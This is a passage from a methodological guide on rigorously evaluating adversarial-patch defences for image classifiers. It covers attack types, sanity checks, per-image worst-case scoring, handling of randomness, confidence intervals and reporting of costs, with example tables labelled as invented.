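Each distortion must also be tested at several strengths. For ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues started at a strength that lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87% by at most about 3 percentage points. They doubled the strength until accuracy fell below 25% or people could no longer recognise the images. For patches, the laboratory starts at 0.5% of the image area and doubles from there.

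Testing at a single attack strength can give a misleading ranking of defences. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that 17 defences for CIFAR-10 moved at least five places in the ranking when the permitted total squared change varied. They tested norm-limited changes, not patches, but Jedi and DIFFender have shown that patch size affects the scores of patch defences in different ways.

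### 4. Run four kinds of attack

**Fixed attacks.** The laboratory makes patches against the undefended ResNet-50, pastes them into the images and runs the defence on the result. It also uses the ready-made patches from ImageNet-Patch, shrunk to fit the threat model.

Carlini and colleagues advise generating transfer attacks on a model as similar as possible to the defended one. The laboratory therefore trains a second detector on the same data and attacks a copy of the defence that uses it. *TARO* reports that its purifier withstood a test of this kind, in which the adversarial images came from an attack on DiffPure with the same diffusion model and matching random seeds.

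The laboratory runs two kinds of query attack. One kind, which includes the random search for patches by Croce and colleagues, uses the class scores, and the other uses only the final label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query attacks usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues consider more than 100,000 normal in a test, because a tester wants the strongest result and, unlike a real attacker, is not trying to save queries. These attacks often fail when the defence adds new random noise at each query, so the laboratory also runs them with the noise fixed.

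**Adaptive attacks.** The laboratory includes the whole defence in the loss, using BPDA for the threshold and EOT for the noise. A patch can defeat a repainting defence either by hiding from the detector or by making the detector mark the object, so that the defence paints over the thing it should recognise. PAD made the second kind of error without being provoked when it masked people in photographs. With $D_i$ for the detector's score at pixel $i$, $P$ for the pixels of the patch and $O$ for those of the object, one loss covers both routes:

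$$L\big(f(h(x')),y\big) \;-\; \mu\sum_{i\in P} D_i(x') \;+\; \nu\sum_{i\in O} D_i(x')$$

Setting $\nu=0$ gives an attack that hides the patch, and setting $\mu=0$ gives one that uses it as a decoy. The laboratory tries both attacks and several mixtures of the two.

The protocol also runs each attack with specific wrong labels as targets. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein compared an attack that accepts any wrong label with a targeted attack that tries nine likely labels in turn. On CIFAR and ImageNet, the targeted attack reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases.

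Colleagues who did not build the defence should design the adaptive attacks, if possible, and record what failed. Tramèr et al. described their work on each of their thirteen cases in the order they did it, so readers can see which ideas they tried.

### 5. Check that the attacks work

The automatic failure checks of Pintor and colleagues apply to this defence too. Carlini and colleagues add several tests whose outcome the tester can predict:

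- **Unlimited change.** As the patch grows to cover the whole picture, the attack must reach 100% success. If the detector marks everything, the diffusion model invents a new picture, and a correct label would be luck.
- **Defence switched off.** With the threshold set so high that the defence repaints nothing, the attack should do as much damage as it does to the bare network.
- **Fixed noise.** The attack should succeed easily when the defence uses the same noise every time. If it does, the laboratory brings the randomness back gradually and checks that success falls.
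- **Twice the steps.** Doubling the number of steps should change almost nothing. The laboratory also tries at least ten random starting points.
- **A defence known to be broken.** On *Local Gradients Smoothing*, the new attack should do about as much damage as Chiang and colleagues' did.

The adaptive attack should also succeed on nearly every image on which any other attack succeeds. The tester can examine the exceptions to find out what the adaptive attack is missing.

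### 6. Take the worst result for each image

Suppose three attacks leave 60, 55 and 58 of 100 images correct. A paper that reports the strongest attack gives the accuracy as 55%. But the attacks may fool different images:

| Fooled by | Images |
|---|---|
| No attack | 31 |
| Exactly one attack | 26 |
| Exactly two | 28 |
| All three | 15 |

The three attacks fool 40, 45 and 42 images, a total of 127. This matches the table, in which 26 images are fooled by exactly one attack, 28 by two and 15 by all three (26 + 2 × 28 + 3 × 15 = 127). An attacker who can choose among the three for each image succeeds on 69 images, so the accuracy is at most 31%.

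Nobody can work out this figure from the three totals. If $n_a$ of $N$ images survive attack $a$, and there are $k$ attacks, the number that survive them all can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_a n_a - (k-1)N\Big) \;\le\; n_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \min_a n_a$$

which in this case runs from 0 to 55. The laboratory therefore has to save the result for every image and every attack.

The gap is often much smaller in practice, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. For one defence that Croce and Hein tested, the four attacks in AutoAttack left 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% accuracy separately, and 29.4% together. With patches the gap can be very large because each position acts like a separate attack, as Kimhi and colleagues showed by testing every position.

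The laboratory can save time, as AutoAttack does, by skipping images on which a faster attack has already fooled the classifier. It should still run the adaptive attack on some of those images, or it can't tell whether that attack is the strongest. Scionis and colleagues save more time by dividing a fixed number of passes among attacks according to how much each extra pass improves the result. When the sum of the squared pixel changes was limited, their method with 4,000 passes did at least as well on 12 of 13 defences as AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566.

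### 7. Repeat the random runs and state the sampling error

The imagined defence can label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes a fault in AutoAttack to this kind of variation. AutoAttack's code accepted an adversarial image after a single wrong label, even if the defence usually labelled that image correctly. The paper's corrected version runs the defence 20 times on each candidate image and keeps the one it labels correctly least often. The laboratory does the same, then scores the defence on ten fresh runs with the chosen image, so that luck in the selection doesn't affect the score.

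Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call an attacker's gain from resubmitting the same image the "Nag Factor". If the defence labels image $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, the share of images that survive $N$ tries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,N}$$

The share of images classified correctly on all ten tries depends on how the $p_i$ vary between images, as well as on their average. Two defences can both have 80% accuracy on a single try but differ widely over ten. If every image has $p_i = 0.8$, only 11% of images are classified correctly all ten times. If 60% of images have $p_i = 1$, 20% have $p_i = 0.9$ and 20% have $p_i = 0.1$, the figure is 67%. Since the threat model allows ten tries, the laboratory counts an image as correct only if all ten runs give the right label.

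Lucas and colleagues also tested how much protection randomness gives. Under a gradient attack, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% when it always used the same one. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising and recommend defences without randomness where possible. The 88% may be too high, because gradient attacks work less well against fresh noise.

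Even a perfect attack leaves sampling error, because the test covers only some of the possible images. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% interval extends either way by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is 4.5 points either way with 400 images, 4.0 with the 512 images common in tests of purification, and 2.8 with 1,000. Narrowing it to one point either way requires about 8,100 images. ExecutiveGov reports that draft guidance from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation calls for evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors.

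Repeated runs on the same images reduce only part of this error. With $R$ runs per image, the variance of the average accuracy is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nR}$$

and more runs shrink only the second term. If that term makes up 0.06 of the total 0.21 at 70% accuracy, going from one run to 20 on 400 images narrows the interval from 4.5 points to 3.8. The spread between runs is therefore not a substitute for the sampling error. For one random defence, Croce and Hein report 26.3% accuracy on 1,000 images with a standard deviation of 0.85 over five runs, but the 95% interval for the choice of images is about 2.7 points either way.

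Neither calculation allows for an attack that is too weak.

### 8. Report the results and the costs

The table shows how the laboratory could present part of its results. **All the figures are invented.** Each is the percentage of 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly. The columns from "Clean" to "Adaptive" show averages over single runs. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under every attack in all ten runs.

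| Test | Clean | Fixed | Transfer | Query | Adaptive | All attacks, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence: ImageNet, ResNet-50, one square | 80.0 | 1.9 | 22.4 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Main claim: ImageNet, ResNet-50, one square | 78.4 | 71.2 | 66.0 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 34.9 |
| Held-out network: vision transformer | 82.1 | 74.5 | 70.3 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 30.2 |
| Held-out dataset: road signs | 95.0 | 80.2 | 71.9 | 52.4 | 30.8 | 22.0 |
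| Held-out distortion: one faint square | 78.4 | 49.0 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 36.0 | 25.8 |
| Outside the threat model: two small squares | 78.4 | 60.1 | 57.7 | 50.9 | 33.5 | 22.5 |

The last column has a sampling error of at most three points either way. On the main test, the defence would score 71.2% if only the fixed attack were used, about twice its score when all the attacks are counted.

The row for faint squares contradicts the main claim. The main threat model allows faint squares, so accuracy against all squares cannot be higher than accuracy against faint ones. The main attacks must have missed many patches that fool the classifier. Counting an image as correct only if it survives the attacks in both rows might leave an accuracy of 23.1%, which becomes the new upper bound for the main claim. The laboratory should then restart its main attack from the faint patches, which may lower the figure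 again. Without a certificate, the laboratory has no lower bound above zero.

The costs belong next to these results:

| Cost (invented figures) | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images in which the detector marks a patch | – | 6.0% |
| Time per image if the defence repaints nothing | 8 ms | 31 ms |
| Time per image if it repaints a region | – | 900 ms |

A false-alarm rate of 6% is high when attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 carries a patch, the defence repaints about 600 clean images for every real patch it finds. For defences that reject images, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how the results change with the threshold, and the same plot is useful for defences that repaint them.

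The system takes 83 milliseconds on average to process a clean image, but an attacker who sends only images that trigger repainting can make it almost eleven times slower. The laboratory should therefore also measure running time on attacked images.

Whether the defence is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. It loses 1.6 points of accuracy on clean images and gains at most 22.0 on attacked ones, from 1.1% to 23.1%. If all errors cost the same, it pays only when the share of attacked images exceeds

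$$q^* = \frac{1.6}{1.6+22.0} \approx 6.8\%$$

A system that is rarely attacked with patches would do better without the defence, unless the errors an attacker can cause are much more harmful than ordinary ones.

The laboratory should compare its defence with earlier ones using the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each, at the same patch size where possible. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting robustness and clean accuracy together. A new defence is a clear improvement only if it is better on one and no worse on the other. For a defence this slow, running time should count as a third measure.
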